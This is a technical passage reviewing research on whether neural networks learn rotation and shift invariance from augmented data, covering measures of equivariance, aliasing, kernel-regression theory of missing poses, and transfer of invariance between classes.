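Moskalev and colleagues plotted the activity of the augmented network's second-to-last layer with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Rotated copies of the same digit could land far apart, but still within the region of the correct class. They argue that when such an arrangement fully satisfies the training objective, training does not push the network toward stricter invariance.

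Large distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, because the method preserves which points are close together better than how far apart distant points are. The logit error still supports what the plot shows. The final layer computes the logits as a linear function of the activity before it, so if two rotations produce different logits, they must also produce different activity before that layer.

Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network learned a separate set of features for each orientation. But a tied network also has separate features for each orientation, since it can store four rotated copies of every filter. It is invariant because the copies match exactly and pooling gives them equal roles. Determining how close an augmented network comes to this arrangement requires comparing its hidden features with one another.

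### Invariance that appears late

Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten whose weights were tied across rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, all on randomly rotated MNIST digits. Each network had six convolutional blocks and a linear layer, and each classified more than 98% of the test images correctly.

The output of a convolutional block is a stack of feature maps, or channels, each showing where one filter matched. For each block, Kvinge and colleagues rotated a channel's response to the original image and used cosine similarity to compare it with the same channel's response to the rotated image. If the block is equivariant channel by channel, the two are the same. Rotating the image also reorders the channels of the tied layers in a known way, and the comparison accounted for this.

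The tied networks were much more equivariant by this test. The ordinary networks' equivariance jumped slightly at the start of training and then levelled off, but their final features and probabilities kept becoming more invariant throughout training. The tied networks led on those two measures too, but by less. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks' invariance seems to come from their final layers and was not built up through equivariant layers.

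The reversed ranking under cosine similarity, mentioned earlier, appeared only when Kvinge and colleagues divided by the typical similarity between different images. This may be because tied networks keep rotated copies of each digit closer together, while ordinary networks push different images further apart. That would fit Moskalev and colleagues' finding that rotated copies were scattered, since a classifier can still work when the copies are widely spread if the classes are far enough apart.

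### Invariant functions with asymmetric parts

A lack of symmetry in the layers doesn't prove a lack of invariance in the network. Kvinge and colleagues prove this with a function that takes two numbers and ignores their order:

f₁(x, y) = (2x, y)

f₂(u, v) = (u + 2v)/4

f₂(f₁(x, y)) = (2x + 2y)/4 = (x + y)/2.

The function f₁ doubles only the first number, and f₂ gives twice as much weight to its second input. Neither treats the two numbers alike, but these differences in weighting cancel when f₂ is applied to the output of f₁. For example, f₁ changes (1, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and f₂ then gives ½ for both.

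This makes the word "genuine" harder to apply. The combined function is exactly invariant for every input, and its gradient, (½, ½), is as symmetric as a tied network's. It would score perfectly on logit error, KL divergence and saliency similarity, because these measures depend only on the function, not on the layers that compute it.

A tied network can compute any invariant function, because orbit averaging is a form of tying and leaves an invariant function unchanged. If "genuine" invariance refers to behaviour, it therefore can't depend on whether the weights are tied, and if it refers to the internal mechanism, the three measures can't establish it.

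Moskalev and colleagues refer to an invariant "decision-making process", which suggests an internal mechanism, but they measured behaviour. Their negative result holds whether the phrase means mechanism or behaviour, because a network whose logits change when its input is rotated isn't exactly invariant. The asymmetric layers that Kvinge and colleagues found wouldn't have been enough to show that a network lacks exact invariance.

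### Rotated copies of the same feature

The channel test also misses symmetry in which channels swap roles. Suppose one channel detects horizontal edges and another detects vertical edges. Rotating the image by 90 degrees swaps their responses. The layer may be perfectly equivariant, but a test that compares each channel only with itself will give it a poor score.

Kvinge and colleagues looked for such swaps in the weights of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after training it on MNIST. They rotated randomly chosen slices of filters by multiples of 90 degrees and measured each one's distance to the nearest slice of any other filter. The distance was zero in a version with tied layers but not in the ordinary versions. In those, it didn't change significantly during training, with or without rotated images, except for a slight rise in a network first trained on photographs. The researchers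 call these experiments preliminary and say the results don't rule out learned swaps.

Other networks also show good evidence of rotated copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It had curve detectors in ten orientations, along with rotated families of detectors for lines, edges and changes in texture. To check whether two detectors are rotated copies, researchers can find images that activate one, rotate the images and see whether the other responds.

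The weights between layers showed the same pattern. If T rotates a feature into its next copy, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the set of weights from feature a to feature b. Weight-tying would force the two sides to be equal. For example, InceptionV1 built circle detectors by combining curve detectors from every orientation, with the weights for each curve rotated to match. A tied network does much the same when it applies rotated filters and pools the results.

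Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had sixteen rotated copies each and the other half were invariant to rotation. It developed similar families of curve and boundary detectors. They hadn't tuned the network and called its accuracy "abysmal", so the experiment provides little evidence about whether tying weights helps.

The natural symmetry was incomplete. Some families were missing rotated copies, and Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples for having unusually clean weights. Rotated copies also became less common in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs were common instead, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. This is probably because edges and curves occur at every angle in the photographs, but dogs are rarely upside down. A network can therefore have many rotated curve detectors without being invariant to rotation.

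### Does training on rotated images add more copies?

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, designed a measure that allows for rotated copies in different channels. For each channel's response to the rotated image, it searches all the channels for the original image and keeps the best match after rotation:

equivariance of channel c = max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g f(x)_c′).

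Here S is the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's mean before comparing. Cosine similarity doesn't, so it tends to be higher in layers with higher average activity. In one trained network, the cosine score correlated with the level of activity at 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the Pearson score. Kvinge and colleagues' channel test used cosine similarity, so differences in activity may have affected its comparisons between layers.

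Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of MNIST, after removing the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8, some of which look similar when rotated. The first version had upright digits. The second had digits rotated randomly by multiples of 90 degrees, with their labels unchanged. In the third, the network had to name both the digit and its rotation, so it couldn't discard the orientation.

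In the early and middle layers, the equivariance score was much higher than the score for channels that stayed the same under rotation. The networks had therefore spread rotated versions of a feature over several channels, as Olah and colleagues had seen in InceptionV1. The three versions of the task gave similar scores until late in the network, so training on rotated digits added little to the early symmetry that the network also learned from upright digits. These results agree with Kvinge and colleagues' finding that invariance appears late, but they also show that early layers have some rotational structure.

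The scores may be inflated, because each layer had 20 channels and the best of 20 matches will be fairly good even if none is a true copy. This bias affects all three versions of the task, so it matters less when comparing them.

In experiments on shifts, augmentation affected earlier layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs cropped at random positions, which shifts them. The cropping raised the scores in the middle and late layers as well as at the output. Allowing matches between different channels made no difference, so the networks had become more consistent within each channel rather than learning shifted copies of their features.

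Narrower networks also learned more symmetry than wider ones in their intermediate layers, but a similar amount at the end of the network. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest this is because a network with fewer channels has to represent images more efficiently.

### Adding up the error of each layer

None of these measures shows how much one layer's asymmetry contributes to the error at the output. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, calculated this by making the transformation very small. If R_θ rotates an image by an angle θ, the Lie derivative of a network f that should be invariant is

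Lf(x) = the derivative of f(R_θ x) with respect to θ, at θ = 0.

The Lie derivative, Lf(x), is the rate at which the output starts to change as the image x starts to rotate. For a feature map, which should rotate with the image, one rotates the map back before taking the derivative. The local equivariance error is the average squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs.

If the derivative is zero for every image, the network is invariant to rotation by any angle, since a large rotation is a series of tiny ones. In practice, researchers measure the derivative only on a sample of images, so it mostly describes small transformations. It also doesn't apply to a group that contains only quarter-turns, because that group has no small rotations.

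The chain rule divides the error between layers. For a network that applies h and then f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The error of h therefore reaches the output only after f has amplified or reduced it. The two terms are vectors and can cancel, much as the asymmetries of f₁ and f₂ cancel in the example with two numbers.

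Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and have much less translation symmetry built in. More accurate models tended to have lower error for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage, even for shifts. Larger models, more data and better training methods all reduced the error.

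Bruintjes and colleagues found more symmetry in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks than in those of transformers, and more in narrow networks than in wide ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Gruver and colleagues, who compared final outputs. Both results could hold if transformers and wide networks acquire more of their invariance in later layers.

Gruver and colleagues also took a vision transformer pretrained on other images and trained it further on digits rotated by any angle. It misclassified 1.14% of the test images. Among networks with built-in symmetry, Cohen and Welling's original misclassified 2.28% and a later one 0.68%. A learned solution can therefore compete with built-in symmetry on accuracy, although a direct comparison would have to remove the advantage of pretraining. The error rate is also only indirect evidence of invariance.

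### Measures that leave the hidden transformation open

Measuring equivariance in a hidden layer requires a rule for how its features should change when the input is transformed. Kvinge and colleagues assumed that each channel rotates like an image, and Gruver and colleagues made the same assumption about feature maps. A layer that perfectly followed a different rule would still score badly.

A useful measure of equivariance has to restrict which rules can turn the features of an image x into those of the rotated image gx, without choosing one rule in advance. If every rule were allowed, any layer that gives different images different features would count as equivariant, whatever it had learned, because a rule could recover x from its features, rotate it and apply the layer again. Two measures from 2026 restrict the rules in different ways.

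Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, allow linear rules that act on positions in the feature map. Their measure works as follows.

1. Record a layer's feature maps for a batch of images and for transformed copies of them.
2. Arrange each set in a table with one row for each position and one column for each combination of image and channel. Keep the main patterns, which account for 99% of the variance.
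3. Find weighted sums of positions in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other.

The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. It is high if a linear function of the original features can predict the transformed ones. The invariance score also requires the two weighted sums to use similar weights, so it falls if information has moved to other positions. When Lin and colleagues transformed the feature maps directly as a test, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply. Both scores were close to zero for random features.

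They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small photographs and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees, small shifts and small changes of scale. The equivariance score in the deeper layers was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. The invariance score in the deepest layer was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. Augmentation therefore changed the hidden layers as well as the output. Kvinge and colleagues did not find a similar increase in their channel scores, but they used larger rotations, simpler images and a narrower rule.

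The scores also differed between architectures. In a convolutional ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, while invariance reached 0.14. In a vision transformer, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 and then fell to 0.47, and invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead allow any rule that preserves distances between feature vectors, including rules that mix channels. Their measure, CKALE, uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). It calculates the similarity of every pair of images from their features, does the same for the rotated images, and compares the two tables of similarities. If a rule ρ preserves distances, then

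⟨ρy, ρy′⟩ = ⟨y, y′⟩

for any two feature vectors y and y′. The tables are then identical and CKA equals 1. A value below 1 rules out equivariance under every rule of this kind, without anyone having to find the rule.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested the measure on networks that processed sets of points in space, and compared it with the Lie derivative divided by the size of the features. Lower values are meant to indicate more equivariance.

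| Network | 1 − CKA | Relative Lie derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.042 | 0.64 |
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.25 |

Measured by CKALE, augmentation reduced the error to about a fifth. The Lie derivative ranked the exactly equivariant network last because it used the wrong rule for how the features should change. It ranked the untrained network first because that network barely responded to its input. This criticism applies to hidden features whose rule is unknown. It doesn't undermine the comparison of 410 classifiers in the same way, because class scores are known to follow a simple rule, which is that they should stay the same.

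Schlesinger and colleagues also trained various ordinary networks on six kinds of task, with ten seeds per dataset and model. Augmentation raised the CKA of the final layer in most cases, but not when the task was colouring images. They suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position. They also found that SEIS failed to detect the equivariance of tied networks whose rotations mix channels, because it only allows for changes of position.

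A network can score highly on either measure without having learned a symmetry. A quarter-turn only rearranges pixels, which preserves the distances between images, so the CKA between raw images and their rotated copies is exactly 1 without any network. Early layers may also score highly because their representations still resemble the image. The difference in scores between networks trained with and without augmentation is better evidence of learning than one network's score alone.

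### Built-in symmetry on a pixel grid

Built-in symmetry is often inexact in practice too. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping every second value. Suppose a row of values is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, so every output value changes even though the network applies the same filters everywhere.

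This is an example of aliasing, in which a grid too coarse to record a fine pattern records a false coarse one. Gruver and colleagues calculated the resulting error. In one dimension, it is

(2π)² v² Σ H_n² (Alias(n) − n)², summed over the frequencies n,

where v is the direction and speed of the shift, H_n is the strength of the pattern with n cycles across the image, and Alias(n) is the frequency that the grid records. Frequencies that the grid can represent contribute nothing. But on a grid of eight pixels, six cycles look like two cycles running the opposite way, so Alias(6) = −2. Shifting the recorded pattern moves this component a third as far as it should go, and in the wrong direction.

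The nonlinear functions between layers can cause aliasing too. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and the commonly used ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, also creates higher frequencies. In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues examined layer by layer, these functions and the steps that reduce resolution caused much of the error. In transformers, the initial division into patches contributed the most. In one convolutional network, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for shifts as for other transformations, such as rotations, which suggests a common cause.

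Gruver and colleagues cite studies, including one by Azulay and Weiss that first appeared in 2018, showing that tiny changes to an image can dramatically change a classifier's output. One remedy is to blur the feature maps before shrinking them. In the row above, averaging neighbouring values gives 0.5 everywhere, before and after the shift. Blurring reduced a standard network's error, but Gruver and colleagues got larger reductions from more data, larger models and better training.

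Rotations that don't map the pixel grid onto itself also require interpolation, which can introduce error. Schlesinger and colleagues tested a network with built-in rotational symmetry and found no error at 90 degrees, but at about 115 degrees the error was 13% of the size of the features. Shrinking the feature maps without blurring raised it to 22%, while blurring first brought it down to 15%. CKA, the measure they used, stayed at about 0.999 throughout, so it didn't reflect these changes in error.

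Kvinge and colleagues suspect that interpolation also explains why their tied networks became less equivariant with depth. The tied networks of Moskalev and colleagues would probably also have had some invariance error if the rotations had been by arbitrary angles instead of quarter-turns.

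## Why learned invariance depends on the training inputs

A network can be exactly invariant on every input of the kind it trained on and still fail on others. A small example, devised for this reference, shows how. The linear model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

should give the same output when inputs 1 and 2 swap places and inputs 3 and 4 swap places. In every training example, x₃ and x₄ are zero and the label is x₁ + x₂.

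Suppose one example is (2, 1, 0, 0), with label 3. Augmentation adds the swapped copy, (1, 2, 0, 0), with the same label. The model fits both only if 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 3, so training drives w₁ and w₂ to 1. Training never changes w₃ and w₄, because with squared error the gradient for wᵢ is 2(f(x) − y)xᵢ, and x₃ and x₄ are zero in both examples. If w₃ starts at 0.3 and w₄ at −0.5, they stay there.

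Swapping the inputs changes the output by

f(x) − f(gx) = (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (w₃ − w₄)(x₃ − x₄).

After training, the first term is zero and the second is 0.8(x₃ − x₄), which is also zero for every training input. But the new input (1, 2, 1, 0) gives 3.3, while its swapped copy (2, 1, 0, 1) gives 2.5.

Tying the weights prevents this failure because it forces w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. If w₃ and w₄ start at 0.3, both versions of the new input give 3.3. That output may still be wrong, since the value 0.3 was never tested in training.

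The logit error is zero on training inputs, but the plain gradient still shows the problem because it includes the slopes for inputs 3 and 4 even where those inputs are zero. The gradient is (1, 1, 0.3, −0.5), and its cosine similarity with the realigned gradient is 0.73. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline would not show the problem, since they multiply those slopes by zero.

In this case, a small penalty on the squared weights would shrink w₃ and w₄ to zero and make the model invariant on all inputs. This fits the theorem of Lyle and colleagues about linear models, because the penalty makes the loss strictly convex. Without the penalty, every choice of w₃ and w₄ fits the training data equally well.

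Image data can contain inputs like x₃ and x₄. Moskalev and colleagues padded their digits with blank pixels, and a quarter-turn moves the outermost pixels only to other outermost positions, so those positions stay blank. If blank pixels have the value zero, the loss doesn't depend on the first-layer weights attached to them, however many rotated digits the network trains on.

### A class with missing poses

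More commonly, real data shows some kinds of object in only some poses. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) give the example of a child who handles toys in every orientation but sees heavy furniture from only a few angles. They studied when a network trained on every pose of some classes but only some poses of another will recognise the missing poses.

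Their theory uses kernel regression, which makes predictions from similarities between inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) is a number that measures how similar x and x′ are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with the weights αᵢ chosen so that f gives the correct label for every training input.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that as the layers of a neural network become infinitely wide, training it by gradient descent on the squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The architecture determines this kernel, and training doesn't change it.

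A network with a fixed kernel cannot learn a symmetry from other classes. If the kernel gives an upright 5 and a sideways 5 a low similarity before training, it gives them the same low similarity afterwards, no matter how many other digits the network was trained on in both orientations.

### The error on the missing pose

Take two images from different classes, labeled +1 and −1, and rotate each to N equally spaced angles. Arrange the 2N images in a ring so that the labels alternate. Suppose the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are around the ring. The similarity matrix K is then circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Now leave out one image labeled +1 and predict its label from the rest.

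1. Let z be the list of values at all 2N images, with the known labels filled in. Kernel regression gives the missing image the value that makes zᵀK⁻¹z as small as possible. This is the most probable value if the labels follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance K.
2. Write z = y − εe, where y lists the true labels, e is 1 at the missing image and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the error. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives ε = eᵀK⁻¹y / eᵀK⁻¹e.
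3. Multiplying a wave around the ring by a circulant matrix only rescales it, by a factor called an eigenvalue. The alternating labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the wave with the highest possible frequency. If its eigenvalue is λ_N, then K⁻¹y = y/λ_N, and the numerator is 1/λ_N.
4. The denominator is one of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. These are all equal, because K⁻¹ is circulant too, so each one equals the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

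The result is what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The model's output is 1 − ε, so it predicts the right class if ε is below 1 and the wrong class if ε is above 1.

The smallest case has two images, A and B, and a half-turn, which makes four points in the ring. Let a be the similarity between neighbours in the ring, which belong to different classes, and b the similarity between the two positions of the same image. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a). The eigenvalues of K are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. The last belongs to the alternating wave.

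| a | b | Inverse eigenvalues, highest frequency last | Error | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45, 1.25, 1.25, 5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.71, 1.25, 1.25, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36, 5, 5, 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50, 5, 5, 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In the top row, the missing position of A is more similar to the images of B than to the other position of A, and the model misclassifies it. In the bottom row, it is much more similar to the other position of A, and the model classifies it correctly. The middle rows change one similarity at a time. Either change corrects the label, though lowering the similarity to B (a) is barely enough.

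The model could have learned from B that a half-turn doesn't matter, since it trained on B in both positions. Removing one position of B from training tests whether this helped. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the prediction for A is still 0.78. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, it improves from −1.51 to −0.6, so training on both positions of B had made the prediction for A worse. The second image of B acted only as another nearby example with the opposite label, and the model did not learn from it that turning is harmless.

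Built-in invariance corresponds to b = 1, because an invariant network can't distinguish the two positions of A. As b approaches 1, the eigenvalue 1 − b approaches zero, its inverse grows without limit, and the error falls to zero if a is below 1.

### Class separation and orbit density

Perin and Deny interpret the formula in terms of two geometric quantities. The first is class separation, which is how far apart the orbits of different classes are. Greater separation increases λ_N, which reduces the numerator. The second is orbit density, which is how close together the members of one orbit are. A denser orbit increases the mean inverse eigenvalue in the denominator.

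The first demonstration used two parallel circles of points in three dimensions and a kernel that depended only on the distance between points. Moving the circles apart or adding more points to each circle reduced the error on a missing point. In both cases, the missing point gets the right label because its nearest neighbours have that label.

A network can also label an image correctly at a rotation it hasn't seen without having learned anything about rotation in general. If it trains on an image of the digit 5 rotated by every multiple of 6 degrees except zero, it can label the upright 5 correctly by treating it like the images rotated 6 degrees either way. If the training rotations are 90 degrees apart, none of the training images looks much like the upright 5.

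To test this on trained networks, Perin and Deny rotated every MNIST digit to N equally spaced angles and removed the upright images of one digit class from the training set. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits, using a perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on ordinary test images as on training images, but much worse on the upright images missing from training. Training for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, didn't help. Perin and Deny found that accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually to a high level as the number of angles increased, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had discovered the rule.

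Some of these errors may be reasonable. When the upright 6 is missing, the training set still contains upside-down 9s, which look similar, so the training data support labeling an upright 6 as a 9. This ambiguity affects only the 6 and the 9, though, and the reported accuracy is an average over all ten digits.

Real digits don't form the regular ring that the formula assumes. The orbit of a 4 doesn't interleave evenly with that of a 7, and a nearly round 0 changes little when rotated, so its orbit is much tighter than most. Perin and Deny dealt with this by averaging the similarities along each diagonal of K, which forces K to be circulant. They say that nothing justifies this step in advance, and they tested it by comparing the formula with exact kernel regression on pairs of rotated digits. The two agreed well for perceptrons with one and five hidden layers. The formula also agreed well,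 at least qualitatively, with a trained perceptron of finite width.

With 13 digits per class instead of one, the formula no longer predicted the size of the error accurately, but it still predicted which datasets would be harder. An extension to all ten classes reproduced how a trained perceptron's accuracy gradually rose with the number of angles.

### When part of the symmetry is built in

Convolution alone doesn't solve the problem, even for shifts. Perin and Deny compared two convolutional designs on digits shifted sideways, where pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. One design ended in a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position in the feature maps, and it generalised poorly to the missing shift. The other averaged each feature map over all positions before classifying, and its error was zero to numerical precision.

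In both designs, the feature maps shift when the image shifts, but only the second design discards position at the end. The fully connected layer in the first design has to learn what to do with a feature at each position. If a class never appears at some position in the training images, the layer has no examples from which to learn to recognize it there.

Neither design has a guarantee on rotated digits, but the averaging network made remarkably small errors on them. Perin and Deny don't have a full explanation, but suggest that small patches of a digit look similar after a rotation, so an average over patches changes less than the complete image. In support of this, a version whose filters didn't overlap misclassified some pairs. Building in one symmetry can therefore help with another, but how much it helps depends on the images.

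### What the infinite-width theory leaves open

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks "have no mechanism to learn symmetries" that their architecture doesn't already contain. The theory proves this only for a fixed kernel. Perin and Deny cite work by Fort and others showing that the kernel of a real, finite network changes rapidly in the first few epochs and becomes better suited to the task. This change could in principle bring different poses of the same object closer together, including poses missing from training. In the four-point example, training would then raise b.

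Perin and Deny's argument therefore depends on their experiments with finite networks, where the kernel was free to change and the networks still failed on the missing pose. But almost all of this evidence comes from MNIST, with standard initial weights. They acknowledge that a network might learn the symmetry with other initial weights, datasets or architectures, or with training regimes in which the features change more.

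A bias toward simple functions doesn't make a network invariant to rotations missing from its training data. Ignoring rotation is a simple rule to describe, but networks tend to learn smooth functions, which give similar outputs for inputs with similar pixel values. An upside-down 4 may be closer in pixel values to a 6 than to an upright 4, so smoothness doesn't lead the network to group the two 4s.

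No learner could determine from the training data alone whether rotation matters for this class, because the data doesn't include the missing pose. Wang and colleagues would call the symmetry extrinsic for that class. A person would probably assume that 5s behave like the other digits, but the loss doesn't reward a network for making that assumption.

### Small classes and large ones

A class can also appear in very few positions because it is rare. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks apply what they learn from common classes to rare ones. It used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and three transformations that affect every character in the same way: rotation by any angle, a lighter background, and thicker or thinner strokes.

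For each transformation, 30 training sets were built by putting the classes in a random order and removing images until the class sizes fell steeply from 4,828 images to 5. Every set contained 7,864 images, so the largest class made up 61% of it. More than a third of the classes had only five images. Each image received one random transformation, which was fixed before training, so when the transformation was rotation, the network saw only five rotations of a class with five images.

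Zhou and colleagues then transformed held-out images and calculated the same distribution error that Moskalev and colleagues used, but separately for each class. For all three transformations, the error rose as the classes got smaller. The same pattern appeared in a residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, and in a simpler convolutional network.

The small classes had fewer original characters as well as fewer rotations. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues made more datasets in which every class started with five original images, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of those five. These datasets were easier to learn, but smaller classes still showed less invariance. The number of different transformations within a class therefore seems to matter more than the number of different characters.

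Larger classes also had more influence on the weights, because the network trained on them more often. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this in the original datasets by sampling all classes equally often in the later epochs. This reduced the error, but a clear gap remained between small and large classes. Sampling a class of five rotated characters more often repeats those examples without adding new rotations.

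The size of the effect is uncertain, because the distribution error depends on the network's confidence, which may well be lower for rare characters. Comparing logit errors, scaled by the typical distance between classes, would show how much of the trend remains.

In this experiment, the network trained on plenty of rotated images, but most of them showed the same character. Perin and Deny trained networks on nine digits in every position and the tenth in all but one. Those nine complete classes weren't enough for transfer, but nine is a small number. A network might transfer invariance better after training on many classes that each have many rotations. The datasets in this experiment can't be used to test that, because only a few of their classes were large.

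### Invariance from the variation in natural images

In both studies, the researchers chose the transformations and applied them artificially. Natural photographs already vary in lighting, position and other ways, so a network may become invariant without augmentation. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) investigated this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

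They measured invariance in the features just before the final layer:

(b − d) / b,

where d is the cosine distance between the features of an image and those of a transformed image, and b is the same distance for two randomly chosen images. A score of 1 means full invariance. The divisor b serves the same purpose as the one in the latent G-EED.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and lighting, but less invariant to rotation and to shear, which slants an image. It had a negligible effect on average invariance to zooming in. These results make sense if invariance comes from the data. Objects appear all over the frame and in all kinds of light, but photographers usually keep the camera level, so the orientation of an edge or an outline helps to identify the object.

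In a comparison of ResNet-18 with and without standard augmentation (random crops and mirror images), augmentation added little invariance. It slightly raised invariance to shifts and had mixed effects on invariance to most other transformations. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data is the main source of invariance. Random crops still raised classification accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, so augmentation can improve accuracy substantially without making a network much more invariant.

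One study tested which transformations occur in the data by taking pairs of images from the same class and checking whether transforming one image brought its features closer to those of the other. No single transformation did this consistently across all classes. The best one raised average similarity by only 0.02%, while choosing the best transformation for each class raised it by 3.4%. Colour and lighting changes accounted for 78% of the best transformations. Rotation was best for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position.

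The transformations to which the network became more invariant during training were also more likely to be among the top five for a class. This correlation supports the idea that networks become invariant to the variation in their training images, but Bouchacourt and colleagues didn't test for causation by changing the variation in the photographs and retraining. They also used a trained network's features to identify the variation, so their measurements of variation and invariance aren't fully independent.

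Because classes differ, a network's failure to transfer invariance from one class to another seems less like a defect. A network trained on velvet at every angle shouldn't necessarily become invariant to angle for every other class. Augmentation usually applies the same transformations to every class, and random crops lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes. But choosing augmentations separately for each class didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

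*RECON* (2025) tries to recover a separate distribution of transformations for each class from unlabelled data. It first groups images by features that don't depend on pose, placing two images in the same group if a chain of similar images connects them. It then models how poses vary within each group.

### Methods that carry a symmetry to new cases

When a transformation does apply to every class, a separate model can transfer the invariance between classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model, without class labels, to turn one image into another from the same dataset. It learned to vary features such as background and stroke width while keeping the character recognisable, even for characters with only five examples. They then used its output to augment the classifier's training data, a method they call Generative Invariance Transfer.

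The classifier's invariance became much more even across classes. The table shows its accuracy with every class weighted equally. The results in both columns are for classifiers that were trained with the standard loss, with classes sampled equally in the later epochs.

| Dataset | Without generated images (%) | With generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied backgrounds | 42.2 | 50.0 |
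| Characters, varied stroke width | 39.5 | 49.2 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 |

The training data therefore contained the information needed for transfer, but ordinary classifier training had not used it. However, the generated images were imperfect and could reduce accuracy on large classes that already had enough variety, so Zhou and colleagues applied the method only to the smaller classes on the last three datasets.

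The method also has gaps where it would be most useful. Zhou and colleagues didn't try it on rotation, because they knew of no similar generative model that had learned to rotate images. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Training with the standard loss and a standard set of hand-designed augmentations did better on both CIFAR datasets, reaching 78.8% and 45.5%, so learning the transformations makes most sense when nobody can write them down.

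Another approach gives the network an explicit operation on its internal features that corresponds to rotating the image. It usually requires pairs of images showing the same object before and after the transformation. Perin and Deny report that such methods have had some success with classes absent from training. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) compares these operations to the way people mentally simulate a change of perspective.

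A network could also estimate an object's pose and turn it to a standard position before classifying it. This would work for a new class only if the standard position the network had learned carried over to that class. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) offers some encouragement. A model trained on ordinary videos used the same axis convention for 88 of 129 categories of non-symmetric objects. It also handled categories outside its training vocabulary, although its pretrained component may have been exposed to them. The study concerned pose, so it doesn't show that a classifier using these axes would be invariant.

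Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a far-reaching invariance, using a different kind of data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, they trained small Transformers to classify three-dimensional objects from the coordinates of points on their surfaces. They limited the size of the rotations, shifts or changes of scale applied during training, then tested the networks on larger ones. They report that the networks stayed approximately invariant to these larger changes.

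The architecture helps to explain this for rotations. An attention layer, the main component of a Transformer, gives each pair of points a score that determines how strongly one affects the other. If x and y are the coordinates of two points, the score is proportional to

xᵀBy,

where B is a matrix of learned weights. Rotating the object replaces B in this expression by RBRᵀ, where R is a rotation matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two are equal, and the score doesn't change under any rotation. If B instead doubles the second coordinate, two points at (1, 0) have a score of 1 before a quarter-turn and 2 after it.

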